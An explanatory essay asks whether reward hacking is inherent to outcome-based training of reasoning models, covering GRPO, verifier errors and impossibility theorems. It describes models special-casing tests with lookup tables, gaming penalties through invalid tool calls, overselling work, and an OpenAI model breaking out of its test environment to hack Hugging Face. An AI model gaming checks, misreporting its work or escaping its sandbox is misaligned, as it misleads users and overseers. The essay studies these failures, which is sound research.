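# Is reward hacking built into outcome-based training of reasoning models, or can it be engineered away?

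## What is outcome-based training, and what counts as reward hacking?

Reward hacking occurs when a system trained by reinforcement learning earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. Suppose a programmer asks a language model for a function that reads dates in any common format, and checks the result with six test dates. The model can pass all the tests by writing code that recognizes those six dates and returns stored answers, but the function won't be able to read any other date.

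Reward hacking became a more important problem in late 2024, when developers began to use large amounts of outcome-based training on their strongest language models. Outcome-based training is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result of an attempt, such as a correct answer or a passing set of tests. The resulting models are called "reasoning models" because they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers disagree about whether reward hacking is built into this kind of training.

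### How the training works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Before reinforcement learning starts, the policy has already learned from a large body of text, so some of its responses to a coding task will be right and others wrong. Reinforcement learning then makes the responses that score well more likely, without anyone having to show the model a worked solution.

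A widely used recipe is group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. One round of it goes like this:

1. Take a task and sample a group of attempts from the current policy.
2. Run each attempt through a verifier, the program or model that decides whether the attempt earns the reward. For a math problem the verifier compares the final answer with a known one. For code it runs tests. In the simplest case a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0.
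3. Subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage: (reward − average) / standard deviation.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative advantage become less so.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how an attempt compares with others at the same prompt. If all the attempts pass, or all fail, the model learns nothing from them.

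The full recipe limits how much training changes the model in two ways. It caps the credit a single update can give for moving a response's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. Both use only probabilities and contain no information about whether a response is correct.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. This produced about 5.3 million scored attempts, far more than any team could read.

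### One group of eight

In the date-reading example, the model makes eight attempts and can open the file containing the six tests. Two attempts contain a working date reader. One contains the table of six stored answers, which programmers call special-casing the tests. The other five fail the tests.

| Attempts | What the code does | Does the job? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reads dates in the common formats | Yes | 1 | +1.29 |
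| 1 | Looks up the six test dates | No | 1 | +1.29 |
| 5 | Fails at least one test | No | 0 | −0.77 |

Three of the eight attempts earn the reward, so the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each passing attempt scores 0.625 above the average, or 1.29 standard deviations (0.625 / 0.484). Because the verifier gave the same reward to the lookup table as to the two programs that solve the problem, the update gives all three the same weight.

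If the verifier had caught the trick, only two programs would have passed. The average would have dropped to 0.25, each honest program would have received +1.73, and the lookup table would have received −0.58. The verifier's mistake therefore rewards the hack and also reinforces the honest programs less.

The two kinds of program can gain probability at different rates even though they get an equal push, because honest passes outnumber the hack two to one in this group and an update on one response also changes the probability of similar ones. Over thousands of steps, the hack may spread or die out. Special-casing also occurs in real models. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 survey of cases, includes Anthropic's report that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cased tests as a result of reward hacking during its training.

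### Proxy rewards and accepted errors

Training raises a proxy reward, which is the score the system receives. The true objective is what the designers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on code) as a proxy for working code. Reward hacking means earning the proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective.

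When the reward is pass or fail, these ideas are easy to quantify. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives each response two labels. R is 1 if the verifier accepts the response, and c is 1 if the response is correct. An accepted error is a response with R = 1 and c = 0. The hacked share is the probability that an accepted response is incorrect. In the group above, one of the three attempts that passed was an accepted error, so the hacked share in that sample is one third.

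Outcome-based training maximizes the probability that the verifier accepts a response, whether or not the response is a hack. A policy that passes 60 percent of the time with honest programs gets the same training score as one that passes 60 percent of the time with lookup tables. Telling them apart requires an audit, an independent check of accepted responses by a better source than the verifier, such as a much larger set of tests or an expert who reads the code.

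*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses nearly the same measure, called the "hack fraction". It calculates the share for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so a task the model seldom passes counts as much as one it nearly always passes. Moya and colleagues also use a pooled version, in which frequently passed tasks count more. Both papers assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Real verifiers sometimes do, for instance when a right answer is in an unexpected format, but the simplification keeps the focus on the errors that training rewards.

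### What the term leaves out

Suppose one of the two honest date readers mishandles 29 February, and none of the six tests covers a leap day. The verifier accepts the program, so it is an accepted error, even though the code is a real attempt at the task. Moya and colleagues call every accepted wrong answer a hack, so the hacked share counts the leap-day bug along with the lookup table. Ordinary usage would count only the lookup table, which earns its reward only because the tests cover so few cases. The buggy reader would do well on almost any fuller set of tests. The update reinforces both programs alike, but the difference matters when interpreting the results, because a hacked share of 10 percent could consist mostly of sloppy work.

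A shortcut can be legitimate, depending on what the request asked for. A model that calls a standard date library when the programmer expected new code has still delivered what the programmer wanted. In capture-the-flag contests, which test computer-security skills, the rules explicitly permit moves that would be unacceptable elsewhere.

A shortcut can clearly be reward hacking even when it looks harmless. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a logical rule that separated the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. In their simplest illustration, the eastbound train has a red car and the westbound one a blue car, so a good answer is "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed each train by name with its direction. A verifier that checks only whether the listed trains are labelled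 correctly will accept this answer, but the task was to find a rule, and a list of names cannot classify a new train.

The term also covers two behaviors that can occur separately. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a March 2026 post, distinguishes exploiting a flawed training reward from what it calls task gaming, which is cheating on a task set in a prompt. The two often occur together, since a model that learns to special-case tests in training may then do the same for a customer. But task gaming can have other causes, such as training on documents *about* reward hacking. A released model's cheating on a user's tests is therefore fairly weak evidence of a flawed training reward unless someone has also examined the training.

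Reward-seeking is a different concept because it concerns the reasons for a model's behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. A model can hack a reward without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeking model may also behave well as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, and act against their wishes only when the grader rewards something else.

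### From a boat race to verifiable rewards

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known early case of reward hacking in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that most people understand to be about finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives no direct reward for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would still reflect racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

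The story is not a perfect precedent for a debate about rewarding outcomes because, as DeepMind (2020) pointed out, the boat's targets were a shaping reward, meaning points that a designer gives on the way to a goal to make learning easier. A reward for finishing position alone would have closed that loophole. But DeepMind added that a reward that accurately captures the desired final outcome can also be hard to specify.

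Nobody could write a formula for how helpful a language model's answer is, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the score from people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses, developers fit a second neural network (the reward model) to those preferences, and the policy then trains against the reward model's ratings. Because the reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, it can overrate responses unlike the ones it learned from. A policy optimized hard enough against those ratings will learn to produce such responses. DeepSeek's engineers saw this with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. In the last stage of training R1, they used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked the same problem.

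The alternative was to drop the learned judge wherever a program could check the answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model whose performance improved steadily with more computing power for reinforcement learning. OpenAI didn't say what the reward checked, but it mentioned that safety tests had turned up "interesting instances of reward hacking". Two months later, *Tulu 3* (2024) named the programmatic approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that verifies the answer.

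DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for outcome-based training in January 2025. Its model R1-Zero received one reward for a correct final answer and another, equally weighted, for putting its reasoning in the right format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. The team avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it considered them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training.

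That choice rested on a reasonable expectation that a program comparing two numbers would not reward confident prose or flattery, and would stay reliable through a long training run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that a deterministic verifier removes the error of the reward model, and that the only remaining failure is a solution that passes without being correct. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy went further in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), calling such rewards "objective (non-gameable)" and crediting them with making much longer training possible.

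The one remaining failure is the lookup table. A test suite runs exactly as written, but it covers only what somebody thought to test, and good tests take work to write. When DeepSeek collected contest problems whose official tests were not public, it had a language model write programs to generate candidate tests. It then used known correct submissions to throw out invalid tests and kept the tests that exposed flaws in known incorrect submissions. Even this careful procedure doesn't guarantee that the tests will catch a kind of wrong program that no contestant had submitted. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that the signals in RLVR are objective but narrow, although people often assume it is robust against reward hacking.

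On the structural view, large-scale training that rewards only outcomes leads to reward hacking, however careful developers are. On the engineering view, reward hacking comes from specific flaws in verifiers, environments and training recipes, which developers can find and fix without unacceptable trade-offs.

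## What would it mean for reward hacking to be structural?

People who call reward hacking structural may mean anything from the point that no test suite is perfect to the prediction that developers will never control the problem. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) calls reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". The survey by Wang and colleagues, a different group, also treats it as more than a bug. Evidence that a hack disappeared after a fix answers some versions of this view but not others, so it helps to split the view into five claims.

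| Claim | Meaning | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Every realistic verifier accepts some response that fails the task | Determined attackers can break any verifier | A verifier for a practical task that withstands long, well-informed attack |
| Discovery | With enough optimization, the policy will find such a response | Rare exploits appear late, but they appear | A planted exploit that capable models never use, even in very long runs |
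| Scaling | With verifier quality fixed, hacking grows with training or capability | The hacked share rises during a run and from one model to the next | A hacked share that stays flat or falls |
| Irremovability | No affordable fix keeps pace | New exploits appear as fast as developers close old ones | Equal searches that find fewer exploits each time, at a steady cost |
| Disposition | Outcome training favors pursuing the grader even if the verifier makes no errors | Training on flawless tasks makes models side with the grader against the user | No such shift after long training |

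Accepting one of these claims rarely requires accepting the others. The discovery claim depends on the existence claim, but an exploit can exist without any policy ever finding it. A developer can also expect hacking to grow whenever verifiers stay the same, yet deny that it is irremovable because verifiers can improve. Even someone who believes perfect verifiers are possible can accept the disposition claim, since it concerns what happens when the verifier is right.

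### Existence and discovery

Wang and colleagues' Proxy Compression Hypothesis explains reward hacking in three parts: compression of what people want into a simple score, amplification of the resulting errors by training, and co-adaptation, in which policy and evaluator adjust to each other and settle on shared blind spots. Compression is their argument that these errors exist. The true value of a response depends on many features z, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. The evaluator computes a score C(z), and because C discards information, responses of very different value can get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score the same if they end in the same correct answer.

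Wang and Huang similarly argue that if an evaluation covers only K of the N dimensions of quality, the rest go unchecked. They allow that formal verification might cover every dimension, but consider this unrealistic for AI in general. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), Beren Millidge points out that even the goal "win this game of Go" depends on a computer that a player could in theory hack.

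Defenders of the engineering view can grant nearly all of this, because an exploit that no policy finds does no harm. They can add that many real exploits are ordinary mistakes. *Steering RL Training* studies one that it describes as close to the mistakes researchers really make: the model's code can overwrite the function that runs the tests if a researcher defines the tests in a block of code that runs before the model's answer. The claim that exploits exist is also very hard to refute, since a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would work. For both reasons, little in the debate depends on whether exploits exist.

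Discovery is easier to test. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior the policy sometimes produces, so whether training discovers an exploit depends largely on how often it comes up by chance. Over R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, a hack with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would have come up about five times, while a one-in-a-billion hack would probably never have appeared.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how quickly rare hacks spread during training. The company asked a one-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a particular word without mentioning it in the prompt. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56 percent of stories at the start and took 18 training steps to reach half of them. "Copper" started at 0.31 percent and took 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 percent and had reached 47.7 percent when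 the run ended after 100 steps. This does not establish Prime Intellect's conclusion that there is no safe level of rarity, because even a word that appears in one story out of 600 is common compared with an exploit that takes a dozen coordinated actions.

However, capable models may not need luck to find hacks. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate*, earlier systems mostly stumbled on their hacks, while recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then choose a hack on purpose. Models differ a good deal in how readily they learn to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for hacks. After training on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models got much better at hacking others they hadn't seen, with or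 without being asked to.

Those who think reward hacking can be engineered away reply that training choices affect what a policy finds. Prime Intellect also gave its model writing tasks with explicit rules, such as a fixed number of sentences, and secretly rewarded the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule to get any credit, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" spread to half the responses in 38 steps. When the score was an average over seven rules, so the model could improve gradually, the same spread took 77 steps. The company therefore calls reward hacking "a dynamics problem", because the hidden reward attracts the policy most when the real task offers nothing to learn. But "silver" prevailed in both cases. A better choice of task only delayed it, though that might be enough in a short enough run.

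### Scaling

The scaling claim is about what happens when verifier quality stays the same. A rise in hacking from one generation of models to the next doesn't establish it, because verifiers and environments change along with the models.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has evidence that comes fairly close. It ran models on two software benchmarks, first in the standard setup and then in a stricter one that blocked ways for answers to leak. On SWE-bench Pro, the gap between the two scores was under 1 point for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but 14.1 points for the newer Opus 4.8 and 20.7 for Cursor's own Composer 2.5. This is better evidence than a count of incidents because all the models faced the same checks. However, it measures cheating on a benchmark rather than in training, and the models' training may have differed in much more than its amount.

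Reports from inside the industry conflict on whether reward hacking is getting worse. For a project with the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI labs and companies that build training environments. They wrote that models had become better at not hacking over the previous year. Millidge wrote in August 2026 that hacking had grown worse and more sophisticated with scale. Neither account separates the effect of the models from the effect of the checks they faced.

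Controlled experiments suggest that reward hacking depends on the conditions of training. Moya and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and found that correctness fell as acceptance rose when half of the accepted responses were hacks at the start, but both rose throughout when only a tenth were. Verifier quality matters too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weaker judge and with a stronger one. Across the study's medical and science questions, the weaker judge agreed with a reference panel 76 to 82 percent of the time and the stronger one 92 percent. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. An engineer would say that the stronger judge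 represents the normal situation, since developers can replace a bad verifier as the model improves.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games and found that, for most models and games, hacking increased with difficulty. A stronger model finds a given task easier, so greater capability might reduce hacking on a fixed set of tasks, but developers change the tasks as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described replacing a task with harder ones once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. This keeps the model near the limit of its ability, where hacking is more likely.

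*We need to RL less* attributes much of the recent hacking to this practice. It proposes using tasks that a model passes in about four tries instead of tasks that may take 64. That would be a simple fix if it worked, but the post includes no experiment showing that it does, and easier tasks might also teach the model less.

### Irremovability and the comparison with software bugs

Most of the practical disagreement is about whether reward hacking can be removed. Wang and Huang describe a cycle in which developers discover a hack, patch the reward, and then find a new hack somewhere they hadn't checked. They expect the cycle to get worse as models gain more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a budget for checks that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of the pairs. If they are right, giving the same model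 more tools should lower the quality of whatever its evaluators don't check. They still recommend covering the riskiest gaps and improving what the model itself prefers, rather than trying to eliminate hacking entirely.

Millidge argues that a strong enough policy will eventually find something that the judge's human labels didn't cover. The policy can make endless attempts and get a score for each one, but the judge's knowledge of what people want comes from a limited supply of those labels, at least for difficult cases. Training the judge alongside the policy helps for a while, but doesn't create new information about what people want. The co-adaptation part of the Proxy Compression Hypothesis raises a similar worry.

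Software is a counterexample to the idea that flaws which always exist can't be removed. Large programs always contain bugs, yet programmers fix individual bugs every day and most software is good enough to use. Someone who thinks reward hacking is similar accepts that models will always find some hacks but thinks those hacks can be fixed.

Security researchers have long argued over whether software flaws are sparse enough that each repair makes a program noticeably safer, or so dense that one repair makes no difference. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed settling this with a method biologists use to count frogs in a pond. Suppose testers find 78 exploits in a verifier, the developers fix them all, and an equally thorough second search finds 57. If each search catches the same fraction of the exploits present, then 78/N = 57/(N − 78), where N is the original number of exploits.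 N is therefore about 290, and around 155 exploits remain undiscovered. The repairs are clearly working. If the second and third searches had also found 78 each, exploits would be too dense for repairs to matter.

The method assumes that nobody adds new exploits. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) argued that researchers can secure a single program, such as the Chrome browser, while the world writes new code so fast that the total number of flaws keeps growing. Similarly, an AI company could harden any one training environment it chose and still add exploits faster than it removes them, because it keeps buying new environments.

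Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) is more hopeful. Its team fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release after a search with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier search with a weaker model had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite", but Geer's test requires later searches of equal strength to find less, and here a stronger search found more. Mozilla also says its conclusion depends on people still being able to understand the code, which may stop being true as AI writes more of it. Jonathan Spring's *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) concludes instead that any modern software in use always has more vulnerabilities to find.

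The comparison is also imperfect because patching a verifier changes what the policy learns, while patching a browser leaves its remaining bugs as they were. After the patch, training discourages the hacks that the verifier catches and keeps reinforcing those it misses, so the remaining hacks may be harder to notice.

The most direct defense of the engineering view is *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026) by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who argues that the bad behavior of current models is probably "largely a data problem", because even carefully made tasks are full of mistakes. Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that experts had reviewed one by one. A model trained on the flawed problems could have earned the reward only by getting around the grader. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming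 tasks, and found that 18.8 percent of the audited tasks had tests for features that the task description never mentioned. 1a3orn guesses that four to ten people with a tenth or a fifth of a lab's training environments could probably find the cause of the misbehavior in a month or two. The essay also quotes Sara Price of Anthropic, who names "strengthening environments" as the main defense against reward hacks.

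1a3orn is puzzled that hacking persists even though the proportion of leaky environments is probably falling. One suggested explanation is that many environments contain no simulated user, so a model that stops and reports that it is stuck can never earn a reward and, after enough training, learns never to stop. Developers could fix this flaw too, although different companies build the environments and may disagree about when a model should give up.

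Millidge found a similar flaw in a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face in search of answers. As he reconstructs it, the task was impossible because the necessary files were missing, and the model had no way to report this. He believes that reward hacking can't be eliminated under unlimited optimization, but he doesn't think this explains today's failures, because developers are still "extremely far away" from the best they could do.

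In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor describe fixing two reward hacks in a coding model trained on the reactions of real users. They had been discarding any attempt in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. They fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later the model began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. They write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report", but this is true only of hacks that can be detected. A user who is satisfied with a subtly wrong program won't report anything.

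Repair doesn't look prohibitively expensive so far. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a training task at about $200 to $2,000, while the company Mechanize estimates that a developer spends around $2,400 on computing power for each task. Skilled labor seems to be the tighter constraint, since robust graders need many rounds of checking and managing the experts who build tasks is difficult. Models could do some of this work. *RLVR that rewards red teaming the training environment* discusses rewarding them for reporting flaws, though one reader objected that they would just hack the reward for reports instead.

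Companies have a strong incentive to fix many kinds of hacking, but *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* warns that some may settle for quick fixes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* finds that models oversell or fake their work mostly on large, difficult tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. Reward hacking may therefore be removable in routine coding but not in long research projects, where even an expert audit is slow and uncertain.

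### Disposition

If developers built a verifier that never accepted a wrong answer, the hacked share would be zero, but the model might still learn to aim at satisfying the grader. The disposition claim is about this reward-seeking.

Steven Byrnes argues in a comment under *We need to RL less* that reinforcement learning strengthens the "ruthless and relentless pursuit of a high score", whatever the reward function is. He says that language models get some human decency from imitating human text, and that further reinforcement learning dilutes it.

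Those who think reward hacking can be engineered away reply that a flawless verifier rewards a grader-focused model no more than an honest one, so any drift toward focusing on the grader must come from something else in the training, which developers could change. 1a3orn cites an experiment that partly supports both sides. Researchers generated solutions with a prompt that permitted special-casing, removed every solution that special-cased, and trained a model on the rest. The model still hacked far more than before. Filtering out the hacks wasn't enough to prevent hacking, but the cause was a prompt that the researchers had chosen.

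### Outcome rewards or any proxy?

A person could accept all five claims and still be unsure what causes reward hacking. It might be structural to outcome rewards in particular, because they ignore how the model reached its result, or to optimizing any proxy, because every score leaves something out.

Most of the structural arguments apply beyond outcome-based training. Wang and Huang say that theirs holds for any training method, and Byrnes's applies to any reward function. Wang and colleagues find the same flaw in RLHF, in RLVR, and in training on the judgments of another AI model. They also identify one gap particular to RLVR, which they call process-outcome decoupling, where the verifier checks the final answer and ignores the reasoning.

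The difference matters for hybrid rewards, which add judgments about the steps or the intent to the outcome. Judging the process should help if reward hacking comes from ignoring it, but if hacking comes from optimizing any proxy, a hybrid reward is one more proxy. Millidge makes this point about adding a learned judge and a monitor of the model's reasoning, arguing that the policy maximizes the combined score. A hybrid might still reduce hacking by being a more accurate proxy, but that would be an ordinary engineering improvement, and its size can't be predicted from the general structural argument.

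Models also hack rewards that aren't based on outcomes alone. The CoastRunners boat collected points along the way, DeepSeek's helpfulness reward came from a learned model of preferences, and Cursor's Composer learned its hacks from a reward based partly on users' reactions. The medical model that got worse under the weaker judge was trained on rubrics. These cases suggest that hacking has a more general cause, but outcome-only rewards could still make it worse. To show that they do, researchers would have to find more hacking under an outcome-only reward than under a hybrid reward with the same error rate.

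## Do the impossibility theorems show that reward hacking cannot be avoided?

Two mathematical arguments give the structural view its strongest support. A 2022 theorem proves that almost every imperfect reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Wang and Huang's 2026 model implies that a system trained on an incomplete evaluation will neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out. Neither shows that outcome-based training must lead to serious hacking, and other theorems give conditions under which training on a flawed reward still improves the policy.

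### When two rewards can conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the average score of a policy π under the proxy reward, and J₂(π) its average score under the true one. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

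The proxy prefers π′, although π is really better. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is unhackable. Any plan that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more rewarded room, which makes up for the loss of 1 if the kitchen is skipped, so the owner is never worse off.

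Leaving something out of a reward can therefore be harmless, but in this example that depends on the robot having only eight possible plans. Suppose it can also choose at random. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the kitchen every time scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the worse plan now has the higher proxy score.

Theorem 1 generalizes this to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning one with room to adjust the policy's probabilities slightly in every direction. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set and neither is trivial (giving every policy the same score), they must be equivalent, which means they rank all the policies in the same order. So the only safe proxies are trivial ones, which are useless, and ones that rank policies exactly as the true objective does.

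The reason is geometric. To get a policy's average score, we multiply each action's reward by how often the policy takes that action, then add the results. Each reward function therefore points in some direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless two reward functions point in the same direction, some small change in the frequencies raises the average score on one and lowers it on the other. Such a change is always possible within an open set of policies. Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy score.

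A language model gives every response some probability, and the set of all policies that do this is open. But a real network has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts, so it can't adjust each text's probability independently, and the theorem may not strictly apply to it. This is weak support for the view that reward hacking can be engineered away, because a verifier is usually hackable if it accepts even one wrong answer. For example, a policy that writes a working date reader 60 percent of the time scores 0.6 both with the verifier and on the real task, while a policy that always returns the lookup table of test dates scores 1 with the verifier and 0 on the real task.

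Unhackable proxies are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. Theorem 2 originally stated that for any reward and any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent. The proof gradually rotates the true reward toward one that reverses some preference between policies. Two policies must tie before their ranking reverses, and the reward at the moment of the tie is the required proxy.

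*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that Theorem 2 also requires that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line. With only two policies, every non-trivial reward gives one a higher value than the other, so two such rewards either agree completely or conflict. The paper considers the omission minor, and it also proves Theorem 1 again by a different method. Even the corrected Theorem 2 has little practical use, because its construction starts from the true reward, and developers who could write that down wouldn't need a proxy.

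### Whether training finds the bad policy

Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, but training won't necessarily move from the better policy to the worse one.

The definition also counts conflicts that nobody would call reward hacking. For example, a verifier might never accept a wrong answer but reject right answers in an unusual format. A policy that is always right but uses the unusual format would score 0, below one that is right half the time in the expected format. The rewards are hackable under the definition, even though the verifier accepts no wrong answers. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that policies with a low proxy score and a high true score are much less worrying than the reverse, because training is unlikely to come across them. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They write that hackability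 is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that developers had so far usually been able to avoid hacking with some care.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the bad pair must include the policy that the proxy ranks highest. This is closer to what developers worry about, but real training may stop well short of that policy, and the other policy in the pair might be only slightly better.

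Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy does damage. They generated many small environments, such as grids and branching trees, and drew pairs of random rewards. They treated one reward in each pair as the true one, blended the two to make proxies of varying accuracy, and optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. By Theorem 1, nearly all of these proxies are hackable, so most hackable proxies did no such damage. The figure doesn't predict how often this will happen in language models, because their tasks and rewards are nothing like random draws. Skalse and colleagues report that when other researchers built flawed rewards by hand, hacking appeared in five of nine settings.

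Karwowski and colleagues also explain why the decline tends to come late. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the first steps improve both. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, such as when it already takes an action every time. It must then move along the boundary of what is possible, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. The risk of this falls with a more accurate proxy and rises with more optimization. Moya and colleagues found, using a fixed verifier, that the starting mix of honest passes and hacks also matters in language models.

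### The economics of incomplete measurement

Wang and Huang come closer to a prediction, because they describe what an optimized system does. They adapted their argument from the economics of incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not qualities like curiosity and creative thinking, so these teachers have a reason to neglect those qualities. A footnote reports that in 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, cheated outright, giving geography students answers to a statewide test in order to improve a performance rating.

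The economists concluded that employers should often weaken the incentive. In one of their models, a homeowner hires a contractor whose attention to detail is essential but impossible to measure. The best contract pays a fixed wage, with no bonus even for work the homeowner can measure. This assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and will divide their time as the homeowner prefers. Another remedy is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers.

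Wang and Huang start from five axioms:

1. The quality of a response has several dimensions, N in total.
2. The evaluation reduces them to a smaller number, K.
3. The system's behavior responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. Tools interact, so the number of dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

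They then assume that the system acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities. Let wᵢ be the true value of quality i and rᵢ the reward for it. The effective weight of a measured quality is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, while that of an unmeasured one is only (1 − λ)wᵢ. The number λ, which they call the alignment gap, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designers' real aims, drives the system's behavior. Researchers could estimate it by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation.

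Proposition 1 states that, under the first four axioms, the system never gives an unmeasured quality more than the ideal amount of effort and typically gives it less, so the overall result is worse than the best possible one. Unmeasured qualities have the lowest effective weight relative to their true value, so replacing the true weights with the effective ones shifts effort away from them.

### The size of the distortion

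Suppose a coding model's work has two qualities, correct output and readable code, and the evaluation measures only the first. Both have a true value of 1, and the reward for correct output is also 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. The effective weights are then 1 for correct output and 1 − λ for readability. Because of the square roots, the best division of effort is proportional to the squares of the weights, so readability gets (1 − λ)² / (1 + (1 − λ)²) of the total.

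| λ | Effort on correct output | Effort on readability | Total quality | Loss against the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.414 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 1.412 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 1.342 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 1.095 | 23% |

The theorem shows that some distortion is certain whenever λ is above zero, but the distortion can be anywhere from negligible to severe. The two views disagree mostly about its size, which the theorem doesn't determine. An imperfect fix can also recover much of the loss. If developers add a readability check with half the proper reward weight, the loss at λ = 0.5 falls from 5 percent to 1 percent.

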